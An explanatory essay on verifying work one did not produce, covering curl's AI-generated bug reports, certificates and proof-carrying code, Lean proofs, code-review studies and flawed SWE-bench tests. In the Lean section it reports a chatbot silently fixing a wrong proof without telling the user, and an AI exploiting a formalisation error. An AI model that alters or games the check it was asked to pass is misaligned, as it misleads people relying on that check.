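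curl moved its reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub when the bounty ended, decided that this was a mistake, and moved back on 1 March, still without rewards, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains. By 22 April, Stenberg could report in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the worthless reports had stopped being a problem. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, even though nearly every report now involved AI.

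Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. The evidence that ending the bounty caused it is weak. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so removing the money hadn't put people off. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, also told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

Better reports also increased the workload. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and that most were long and detailed. He was working more than ever, and his wife had become worried about his hours. The maintainers could no longer reduce their workload by getting better at dismissing nonsense, because many of the reports deserved their attention.

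In July 2026, the curl team refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and the posts published with it, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team rested and caught up on neglected features. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. He knew of no harm to users, but said it was too early to tell whether attackers had gained an advantage. The pause may also have only delayed some of the work, since flaws could have gone unreported that month.

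On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The researcher found it with a scanning service that presumably uses the company's AI models. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the vulnerability within hours and brought forward the next release to fix it. If curl had banned AI-assisted reports and managed to enforce the ban, it would have rejected this one.

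Stenberg rejects the advice to "ignore the slop". In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it, he argues that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it leaves users exposed. He doesn't think curl can dismiss minor vulnerabilities either, because other organisations can register them in the public catalogue even if curl refuses to.

Instead, the project has narrowed what counts as a vulnerability and spread the work among more people. curl's disclosure policy now lists problems that the project generally doesn't treat as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks and flaws in experimental features that are off by default. The team closes reports of low or medium severity without action if the problem affects only releases more than three years old. Anyone can check the age of a release, so this rule saves time for both reporters and the team. The team still explains its decision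 when it rejects other reports.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. *Scrutinize our assessments* and its companion posts say that the team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below high severity. Stenberg concedes that publishing a flaw before its fix is released gives attackers a little more time to use it. He also asks reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words, partly because someone who can't write one doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it.

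On 5 November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The reports came with reproducers, programs that trigger the reported problem, so the maintainers could see the behaviour for themselves, but they still had to decide in each case whether it endangered anyone.

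## Asking the producer for evidence that can be checked

The reproducers in those 45 reports saved curl's maintainers from working out how to trigger each problem. A producer can also supply evidence that her work is correct. One commenter in the 2022 thread thought the halting example was misleading because the producer never supports her claim that the program halts. A checker who requires a proof with every program can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

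Asking the producer for checkable evidence can replace an impossible task with an easy one. No method can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, but a computer can easily check a formal proof that it does.

### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that supply a certificate with every answer. The user, or a second, much simpler program, then checks that the certificate proves the answer is correct.

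Suppose a host has two tables and five guests: Ann, Bo, Cy, Dee and Eli. Five pairs have quarrelled and must sit at different tables: Ann and Bo, Ann and Cy, Bo and Dee, Cy and Dee, and Dee and Eli. This can be drawn as a graph, with a vertex for each guest and an edge for each quarrel. The host wants to know whether the graph is two-colourable, meaning that she can colour each vertex red or blue so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

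An ordinary program would just answer yes. A certifying program also supplies a colouring, with Ann and Dee red and the other three blue. The host goes through the five quarrels and sees that each is between a red guest and a blue one.

Then Cy and Eli quarrel as well. The program now outputs "no", and its certificate is the cycle Ann, Bo, Dee, Eli, Cy and back to Ann. The host checks that each guest in the cycle has quarrelled with the next. The colours must therefore alternate, so if Ann is red, Bo is blue, Dee is red, Eli is blue and Cy is red. But Cy has quarrelled with Ann, so Ann would have to be blue. Any cycle with an odd number of edges leads to the same contradiction.

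The program finds the cycle while trying to colour the graph. It colours Ann red and the guests she has quarrelled with, Bo and Cy, blue. From Bo it colours Dee red, and from Cy it colours Eli red, recording whose quarrel determined each colour. It then checks all the quarrels and finds one between Dee and Eli, who are both red. Tracing the colours back gives one path from Dee through Bo to Ann and another from Eli through Cy to Ann. These paths and the quarrel between Dee and Eli make up the cycle. In larger graphs the two paths may meet before they reach the starting point, and then the program leaves out the part they share.

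The programmer needs to know that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, to be sure that the program can always find a certificate. The host doesn't need to know this theorem.

A computer can colour a graph about as quickly as it can check a colouring, so this certificate saves little time. Its advantage is that the host doesn't have to understand or trust the program. In the earlier notation, the program can be outside *S* as long as its answers and certificates are inside. McConnell and colleagues stress that the check must be simple and that the user must also understand why the certificate proves the answer.

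Some certificates make it easy to check that something doesn't exist. For example, a program may report that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. The user can easily confirm that 18 divides both, but also has to know that no larger number does. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm supplies the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the right-hand side, so it must also divide 18 and can't be larger than 18.

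The programmer with the stranger's sorting routine could likewise ask for a version that also reports where each number stood in the original list. Given 2, 3, 1, it would return 1, 2, 3 and the positions 3, 1, 2. A short program can confirm that the numbers are in ascending order, that each position appears once and that each number is the one at that position in the original list. She can then check each list as it comes back, so she doesn't need to know whether the two loops sort every list.

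However, she learns about a bug only when it produces a bad result. If the check fails, either the answer or the certificate is wrong, and either way she has no answer she can rely on. That is tolerable for a seating plan but could be disastrous for a program landing a plane.

McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. They also prove that any deterministic program can supply weaker certificates without becoming much slower. But that construction is artificial and needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which the buyer usually lacks.

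### Proof-carrying code

Someone who runs a stranger's program may need to know before it starts that it can't do any harm. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how the programmer can supply a proof of this that covers every possible run.

The host, the person who will run the program, first publishes a safety policy. It lists what a program may do and under what conditions, what the program can assume when it starts, and what must be true when it finishes. Necula's main example is a machine-code routine that adds up the integers in a list. Under the policy, the routine can assume that it receives a properly built list. It may read only memory that the policy allows, and it must return an integer.

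Next, a simple program goes through the routine's instructions one by one and uses them and the policy to produce a logical statement called a *verification condition*. If this statement can be proved, the routine obeys the policy.

The producer supplies a loop invariant, a claim that holds every time the routine reaches the start of the loop. The invariant is that the remaining items form a proper list and the running total is an integer. The total starts at 0, so the first part of the condition is that if the input is a proper list, then it is a proper list and 0 is an integer. The second part is that each pass through the loop preserves the invariant, and that the total is an integer when the loop ends.

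The second part also requires every read from memory to be allowed. The system stores an empty list as 0 and any other list as the address of its first item. The routine tests for 0 before it reads an item, so the proof can then assume that the list isn't empty. If a programmer deleted the test to save time, she would have to prove that the read is allowed even for an empty list. The policy has no rule allowing that read, so she would have no proof to send.

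The producer proves the condition and attaches the proof to her code. The host recomputes the condition from the code it receives, then runs a small proof checker to confirm that the proof is valid and proves that condition. If someone has tampered with the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it succeeds anyway, the code is still safe.

Native Client required producers to fit their programs to fixed rules, so it rejected many harmless ones. Proof-carrying code lets a producer use any design she can prove safe. Necula optimised the example routine by hand to show this. The producer has to find the proof, but only once.

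According to Necula, the host has to trust only the proof checker and the soundness of the safety policy. The policy includes the rules of the logic, the program that works out the condition and that program's built-in description of what each instruction does. The processor must also behave as described. But the host doesn't have to trust the producer, her compiler or whatever software found the proof.

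A sound policy can still leave out something the host wants. A routine that returned 0 for every list would pass, because the policy requires only an integer, not the correct sum. Likewise, a proof that the accountant's upload routine writes only to its own memory would not stop Birch from overwriting Ash's tax return.

### What a Lean proof settles

Mathematicians use a similar division of labour. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, the producer writes the definitions, the theorem and a proof, and a program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. The user still has to trust the checking program, and to make sure the producer added no axioms and didn't use the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. The user doesn't have to read the proof, so it can be thousands of lines long and come from an AI system that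 nobody trusts.

She still has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, since Lean can't check whether they express what someone meant. Suppose a mathematician asks whether there are whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. He means positive numbers, and mathematicians have known for centuries that the answer is no. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so if he forgets to exclude 0, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ gives a correct formal proof that the answer is yes.

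This has happened with real research questions. People have been working through Paul Erdős's many conjectures with AI tools such as Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. The mathematician John Baez reported that for problem 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof "by exploiting a formalization error". Lean was correct to accept the proof, but the theorem it proved was not the intended one.

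The mistake in problem 124 predates Lean. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, but nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, which proved the easier version within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who cared about Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was correct.

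One precaution is for a person, rather than the AI system, to write the formal statement. For problem 367, Alexeev had Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement himself "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Another is to publish formal statements before anyone has a proof, so that more people can look for mistakes. *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes an open collection of this kind, which Google DeepMind started in May 2025. This doesn't guarantee correct statements either. Buzzard, for example, suspected a fault in DeepMind's version of problem 124.

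### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. But only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

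The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science reports that OpenAI revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair a proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs that lack a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his comments and other early reactions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers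 he looked at cited other people's work better. These are impressions of a few papers, so they are weak evidence of how many of the 722 are wrong.

A written proof helps a checker only if she can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes how a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Editors lose little by doing that with most bad papers, but the policy does more harm when some of the papers may settle questions that mathematicians have worked on for decades.

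In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists rely on has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so other mathematicians could not check it.

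### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A manuscript's written argument can be wrong even when it comes with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the simple theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 those factors give −1, but the expression equals 1. The chatbot replaced them with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without telling the user. Lean accepted the resulting proof, even though the written argument that the user wanted to check was still wrong.

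Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function's derivatives up to some order using another function's derivatives up to four orders higher. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. The Lean version of another inequality has a different bound and a different proof.

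They attribute the mismatches to how an AI system produces such a translation. The system uses the paper as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. This procedure doesn't require the Lean proof to follow the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. Despite the mismatch, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version once she has checked its statement. If she wants to use the paper's four-derivative lemma in her own work, she can't rely on the Lean version and has to check the lemma's written proof.

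The same paper also argues that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with halting, this rules out only a method that works in every case. A reader who finds an ambiguous theorem can often ask its author to choose a meaning.

### Evidence of a flaw

The sign error is an example of a weaker kind of evidence, which shows that a piece of work is wrong rather than right. The error may have been hard to find among hundreds of manuscripts, but once someone pointed it out, OpenAI could confirm it and withdraw all three papers within a day.

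The commenter with the sand pile used this difference to defend delegation. He thought checking code for security holes is hard almost entirely because a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But the defender can leave the search to a critic, perhaps an AI system, and only confirm what it reports.

A critic could give the accountant a useful report such as "Log in as Birch, upload a file called ../ash/return.pdf, and look in Ash's folder." She can try this in a minute, even if she has never heard of the trick with two dots. The report also shows her a requirement she didn't know to include in her specification, which she could not learn from a proof that the code meets that specification.

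The report has to be specific enough for a mathematician to check. When Lee asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's manuscripts, it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That verdict alone doesn't identify an error that a mathematician could confirm, as "the sign in this line is wrong" would.

As another commenter objected, confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. If the accountant's contractor responded to the report by deleting "../" from file names, her test would pass, but the longer name would still get past the deletion.

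The same commenter noted that two flaws can each be easy to fix alone but hard to fix together. A medical test can avoid all false alarms by calling everyone healthy, or avoid missing any cases by calling everyone ill. A critic could easily confirm the flaw in either test, but that wouldn't help anyone design a test that avoids both flaws.

Critics also can't help with flaws that nobody can confirm, which may go unnoticed even if they are common. The hash functions described earlier provide an example. Suppose the contractor leaves an extra account on the accountant's website, with a 256-bit string in the field for its password hash. If he picked the string at random, almost certainly nobody will ever find a password that works. If he made it by hashing a long random password, he can log in whenever he likes. Nobody else can tell which he did, so a critic who suspects a back door can't prove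 it.

In this case she doesn't need proof, because she can delete the account. A suspected flaw she can't confirm is a bigger problem when it's in a part she needs and can't easily replace.

The thread has little evidence about how common such flaws are. One side pointed out that juries are reputed to be unreliable even though lawyers point out the faults in each other's cases, which would suggest that ordinary people often can't confirm a flaw when someone shows it to them. The other side answered that juries may go wrong for different reasons. The argument would need evidence that verdicts are inconsistent with what the lawyers argued, not only with the facts.

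## Reviewing and testing what is delivered

A buyer who receives code without a certificate or a proof can still read it, or pay someone to read it, and can run it and check the results. Reading and running the code both catch serious flaws, but they also miss some. Researchers have measured what these methods miss, but their studies seldom separate the effect of unfamiliar code from the other difficulties of reviewing.

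### Reading code that someone else wrote

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered new users on a website. The researchers wrote the code for the experiment, so no reviewer had seen it before, and they included two security flaws. If the program failed to save a new user, it copied the failed database query, including personal details, into a log file. It also hashed passwords with MD5, an old function that attackers can break quickly.

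The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. They asked the first group only to review the code, and told the other three to look for security problems. The third and fourth groups also got a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, and the other had seven that all applied to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
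| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems made them about three times as likely to find at least one vulnerability. Eight of the 33 reviewers without the instruction did so (24%), compared with 84 of the 117 who had it (72%). Braz and colleagues say the instruction made reviewers "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The checklists added no detectable benefit. Even among the reviewers told to look for security problems, more than half missed the log flaw.

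Some reviewers missed the flaws because they were thinking about something else, such as how well the code was organised. Others didn't know enough to recognise them, including one with a checklist who considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the log flaw worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about logging sensitive data.

The reviewer who approved of MD5 would presumably have used it when writing the code too. Inattention also affects both writing and reviewing. Braz and colleagues describe earlier research in which 40 computer science students wrote code for storing passwords. None of the 20 who got no instruction about security stored the passwords safely, and twelve of the other 20 did so to some degree. The low scores in the first row of the table are therefore weak evidence that reviewing is harder than writing.

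The experiment also had no group that reviewed familiar code or wrote the registration feature. It shows that people miss a lot in unfamiliar code, but not how much of that is due to unfamiliarity. The participants may not be typical either, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment left before the end.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which 146 participants reviewed code that didn't handle its input safely, like the accountant's upload routine. Many missed the flaw at first, but a good number of those found it once the researchers told them the code contained a vulnerability. Everyone who got the warning also got a second look at the code, so the second look may explain some of the improvement. A buyer doesn't get such a warning, because nobody can tell her in advance whether a delivery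 has a flaw.

In a study published in 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some found more partly because they were more willing to report anything suspicious. A buyer therefore can't pick the best reviewer by counting the flaws each one reports. The study can't show whether people do better on code they know, because all 30 developers reviewed the same application.

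### Security defects at Chromium OS

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied reviews that developers did as part of their normal work on Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system in which other developers must approve every change. From 404,878 reviews between 2011 and 2019, Paul and colleagues collected 516 in which a reviewer caught a security defect and 374 in which the reviewers approved a change that contained one.

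The researchers gathered the two groups of defects separately and by different methods, so 516 out of 890, or 58%, is not the share of defects that reviewers catch. The differences between kinds of defect are more informative.

In this sample, reviewers caught all 53 uses of C functions known to be dangerous, and 71 of 75 cases where a program didn't properly release a resource it had finished with. But they caught only 9 of 81 failures to validate input, 8 of 66 failures to control access, and 3 of 65 cases where a program kept using a resource, such as memory, after releasing it.

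Paul and colleagues think the difference comes from how much a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can see a dangerous function on a single line. To notice that a program uses memory it has already released, she has to know what happens elsewhere, perhaps in files the change doesn't touch. To notice that a program doesn't validate input, she has to imagine what someone might send.

The method may exaggerate this pattern. To find the successful reviews, the researchers searched for comments containing any of 105 words, including the names of dangerous functions such as "strcpy", and then read the results. That search easily finds a comment objecting to strcpy, but could easily miss one that asks "What if the name is empty?" The missed defects came from security bug reports, which may leave out dangerous functions that never caused trouble. The exact percentages are less trustworthy than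 the general pattern.

The study comes closer than the experiments to testing familiarity. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect if they had done a larger share of that file's earlier reviews, or if they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. They were less likely to catch it if the change affected many directories. The number of reviewers made no clear difference. Surprisingly, people who had done more reviews in total did slightly worse.

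These results fit the idea of an understood subset *S* that depends on the particular code. Knowing a file and its author helps, while having reviewed a lot of other code doesn't. But Paul and colleagues offer other explanations for the last finding, for example that people with many reviews to do may be tired or rushed. Nobody assigned reviewers to files at random, so those who knew a file may have differed from the others in ways the study didn't measure. Even the reviewers who knew a file least worked on the same project as its author, whereas a buyer of outsourced code may know neither the code nor the programmer.

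A buyer can also combine reading with other methods. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compares four methods on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. The methods were scanning the source code for suspicious patterns with automated tools, attacking the running program with automated tools, having people follow a written test plan, and having people improvise. The code scanners found the most vulnerabilities, but the people who improvised found more severe ones.

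Each method also found some vulnerabilities that the other three missed, so a buyer who wants to find as many as possible has to pay for all four. Four graduate students spent a combined eleven months of full-time work and twenty months of part-time work collecting the data, with help from other students. That time included running the study as well as looking for vulnerabilities.

### Tests that only one solution can pass

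A set of tests is also a checker. Tests that a programmer runs on her own code only have to work on a program she knows, but tests she uses to accept or reject other people's code have to work on any program submitted, including solutions she would never have thought of.

SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI systems that write software, shows how tests can fail at the second job. Each task is a real problem that someone reported in an open-source project. The AI system sees the report and the code, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The tests come from the developer who originally fixed the problem. In 2024, OpenAI helped create an improved version with 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, by having software engineers check 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and other faults, with three engineers for each task.

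Many faults remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and tasks outside the audit may also be faulty.

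In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. According to the report, the diagrams should include the data types that programmers write in their code. The developer who fixed this created a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests try to load a function with that name, which the report never mentions. If a programmer solves the problem but calls her function something else, the tests stop with an error before checking her solution.

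In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the description left out. In one of them, the described problem was that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic missed the answer 0 in certain cases. The developer fixed that problem and two others in a single change, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described problem correctly but fail the tests because of the other two.

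Both sets of tests were reasonable for the developers who wrote them. The first developer knew his function was called `get_annotation` because he had named it. His tests rejected correct solutions only when someone used them to judge code by people who had chosen a different name.

Some AI systems passed such tests anyway because the original fixes were in their training data, so a pass was partly a sign of exposure to the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in a particular version of the software.

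OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, identifying 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

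Another person who audited the whole set wrote in the discussion of *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That figure doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

Tests that are too easy accept incorrect programs. In OpenAI's audit, the agents named this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low, because nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely as the 286 that the filter had flagged. Tests that wrongly pass a program also attract less attention than tests that wrongly fail one, because a programmer whose correct solution fails has a reason to complain.

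### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the benchmark's tests with the judgment of the people who maintain the software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI systems, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

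The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model scored 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else. These are clear false acceptances by the tests. The maintainers rejected others because the code was long-winded or didn't follow the project's standards. Whether those count as false acceptances depends on the property *P*. A buyer who will never change the program may not care about its style, but a maintainer who has to work with the code for years does.

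Maintainers aren't a perfect standard. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, though on average they rated those changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. Many of the rejections probably reflect differences of opinion about good code.

METR also estimated how long a task each model could handle, measured by the time a person would need for it. Going by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but going by the maintainers' judgments, the figure was about eight minutes. METR warns that such estimates are shaky for this benchmark, but considers the large gap between the two robust.

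The tests rarely rejected good changes in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a good change in only one task. OpenAI found many more unfair tests, but it searched among tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample was small and not random, so the two results are compatible.

METR doesn't claim that AI systems can't write acceptable changes. Each system had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise her work after a review. Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, was the newest model in the study, and later models may do better.

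METR also asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long it would have taken them to write a proper change from scratch. Their answers would give something close to a direct comparison of validation with generation, by people who know the code well, but METR's published results don't include them.

### Testing against a program that already works

Testing is much more useful if the buyer already has a program that does the job. The programmer who received the stranger's sorting routine can write her own, run both on thousands of random lists and compare the results. She doesn't have to understand the two loops or work out any answers by hand.

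The same method works for someone who commissions a faster version of an old program or a translation into another programming language. The specification is "do what the old program does", so she doesn't have to write the long list that the accountant needed. She can also reuse the old program's tests, as long as they only give the program inputs and check its outputs. Tests that refer to the old program's internal parts would cause the same trouble as the ones that required `get_annotation`.

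However, a new program that copies the old one also copies its flaws. Suppose the accountant orders a faster upload routine and tests whether it behaves the same as her current one. If a test file is called "../ash/return.pdf", the new routine passes only if it also lets Birch overwrite Ash's tax return. A contractor who fixed this flaw would fail the test, but someone would then look at the difference and might discover the flaw.

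For new features, there is no old program to compare with. Each SWE-bench task includes tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything that worked in the old code. But the old code can't be used to check that the change does what was requested in the report, because the old code didn't do it.

### What 300 passed tests show

Comparing two programs, like any other testing, covers only the inputs that someone tries, though statistics can sometimes extend the result to other inputs. Suppose a routine fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs that users send, and a tester picks each test input independently and at random from those same inputs. Its chance of passing 300 tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. That is about 5% if *p* is 1%, and less if *p* is higher. So if the routine passes all 300 tests, either it fails on less than about 1% of inputs or the tester got a result that had at most a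 5% chance of happening.

A failure rate just under 1% may still be too high, since a routine that handles 1,000 uploads a month could fail up to ten times. The tester would need about three million tests to lower the limit to one failure in a million with the same confidence.

The calculation also depends on drawing the test inputs in the same way as the real ones. Suppose a sorting routine has a bug that drops repeated numbers, so it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A tester tries it on 300 lists, each with ten random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000,000. The chance that a given list contains a repeated number is about 45 in a million, and the chance that any of the 300 lists does is about 1.3%, so the routine will almost certainly pass every test. If the buyer then uses it to sort lists of people's ages, where repeats are common, it will fail often.

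An attacker causes a worse problem because he looks for an input that fails. If the accountant's routine handles 300 ordinary uploads correctly, she can be fairly confident about the next ordinary upload, but she has learned nothing about file names containing "../", which her clients never send. An attacker who sends such names could succeed every time, even if no ordinary upload ever fails.

The calculation also fails if the contractor can see the tests and keeps changing his code until it passes them, because the inputs are then no longer a random sample chosen independently of his program.

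### The cost of the flaws that get through

Whether an imperfect check is good enough depends on how often the work is flawed and how much harm a flaw does. As an invented example, suppose contractors send a buyer 1,000 pieces of work, and 200 of them (20%) have a serious flaw. For simplicity, suppose also that the buyer never refuses sound work.

If her review catches 60% of the flawed pieces, she rejects 120 and accepts the other 80 along with the 800 sound ones, so 9.1% of the 880 pieces she accepts are flawed. If the code is unfamiliar and she catches only 20%, 160 of the 960 pieces she accepts are flawed, or 16.7%.

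Now suppose she could write each piece herself in 40 hours and 5% of her own work would be seriously flawed. Commissioning a piece takes her 15 hours, including specifying and reviewing it. If a flaw takes *C* hours to fix, she expects to spend 40 + 0.05*C* hours on a piece she writes herself. With the better review, she expects to spend 15 + 0.091*C* hours on a piece she commissions, ignoring the time she loses on refused work.

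Commissioning saves 25 hours at the start but adds about 0.041*C* hours of expected repairs, so she loses time overall if a flaw would take more than about 610 hours to repair. With the weaker review, it adds about 0.117*C* hours, and the limit falls to about 214 hours. A flaw in a routine that formats a newsletter would probably take far less time to repair than either limit. For the accountant's upload routine, dealing with one stolen set of tax returns could easily take longer than both.

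Refused work makes commissioning slightly less attractive. With the better review, the buyer refuses 12% of deliveries, so she needs about 1.14 deliveries for each one she accepts. If every delivery takes 15 hours of her time, the limit falls from about 610 hours to 561. With the weaker review, she refuses 4%, and the limit falls from 214 hours to 209.

Strict review can take much more time than this. Suppose she can't follow the unfamiliar code well and rejects anything that looks doubtful, which turns away 80% of the flawed pieces but also half of the sound ones. She then accepts 40 flawed and 400 sound pieces, so 9.1% of what she accepts is flawed, the same share as with the better review. But she now needs more than two deliveries for each piece she accepts, which takes about 34 hours of her time. Commissioning then saves her only about six hours compared with writing the piece herself,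 and it becomes the worse choice once a flaw takes up more than about 144 hours.

With these figures, she would have to catch 79% of the flawed pieces for the work she accepts to be as sound as her own. Two reviewers who each caught 60% would together catch 84% if they made their mistakes independently. But reviewers often miss the same things. Two people who both think MD5 is safe will both approve it, and Paul and colleagues found no clear benefit from extra reviewers.

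The 5% figure for the buyer's own work matters just as much. It assumes that she knows what the program must do and keeps to methods she understands. If 10% of her own work were flawed, commissioning with the better review would always be the better choice in this example, because it would be quicker and slightly safer.

The drop in detection from 60% to 20% is only an assumption, because none of the research on reviewers above measures how far detection falls when the code is unfamiliar. The two rates resemble those for the MD5 flaw, which 61% of reviewers found with a security instruction and 21% found without one. The instruction caused that difference, since the code was equally unfamiliar to both groups.

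Reviewers may also catch less when they have more to review. Paul and colleagues found that longer reviews were more likely to catch a security defect. *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), which discusses data from 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects, reports that the number of comments falls by around 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the tenth file in a change gets about a fifth as many comments as the first. This decline is what one would expect if reviewers got tired, but it doesn't prove that they miss more in later files, since those files might need fewer comments.

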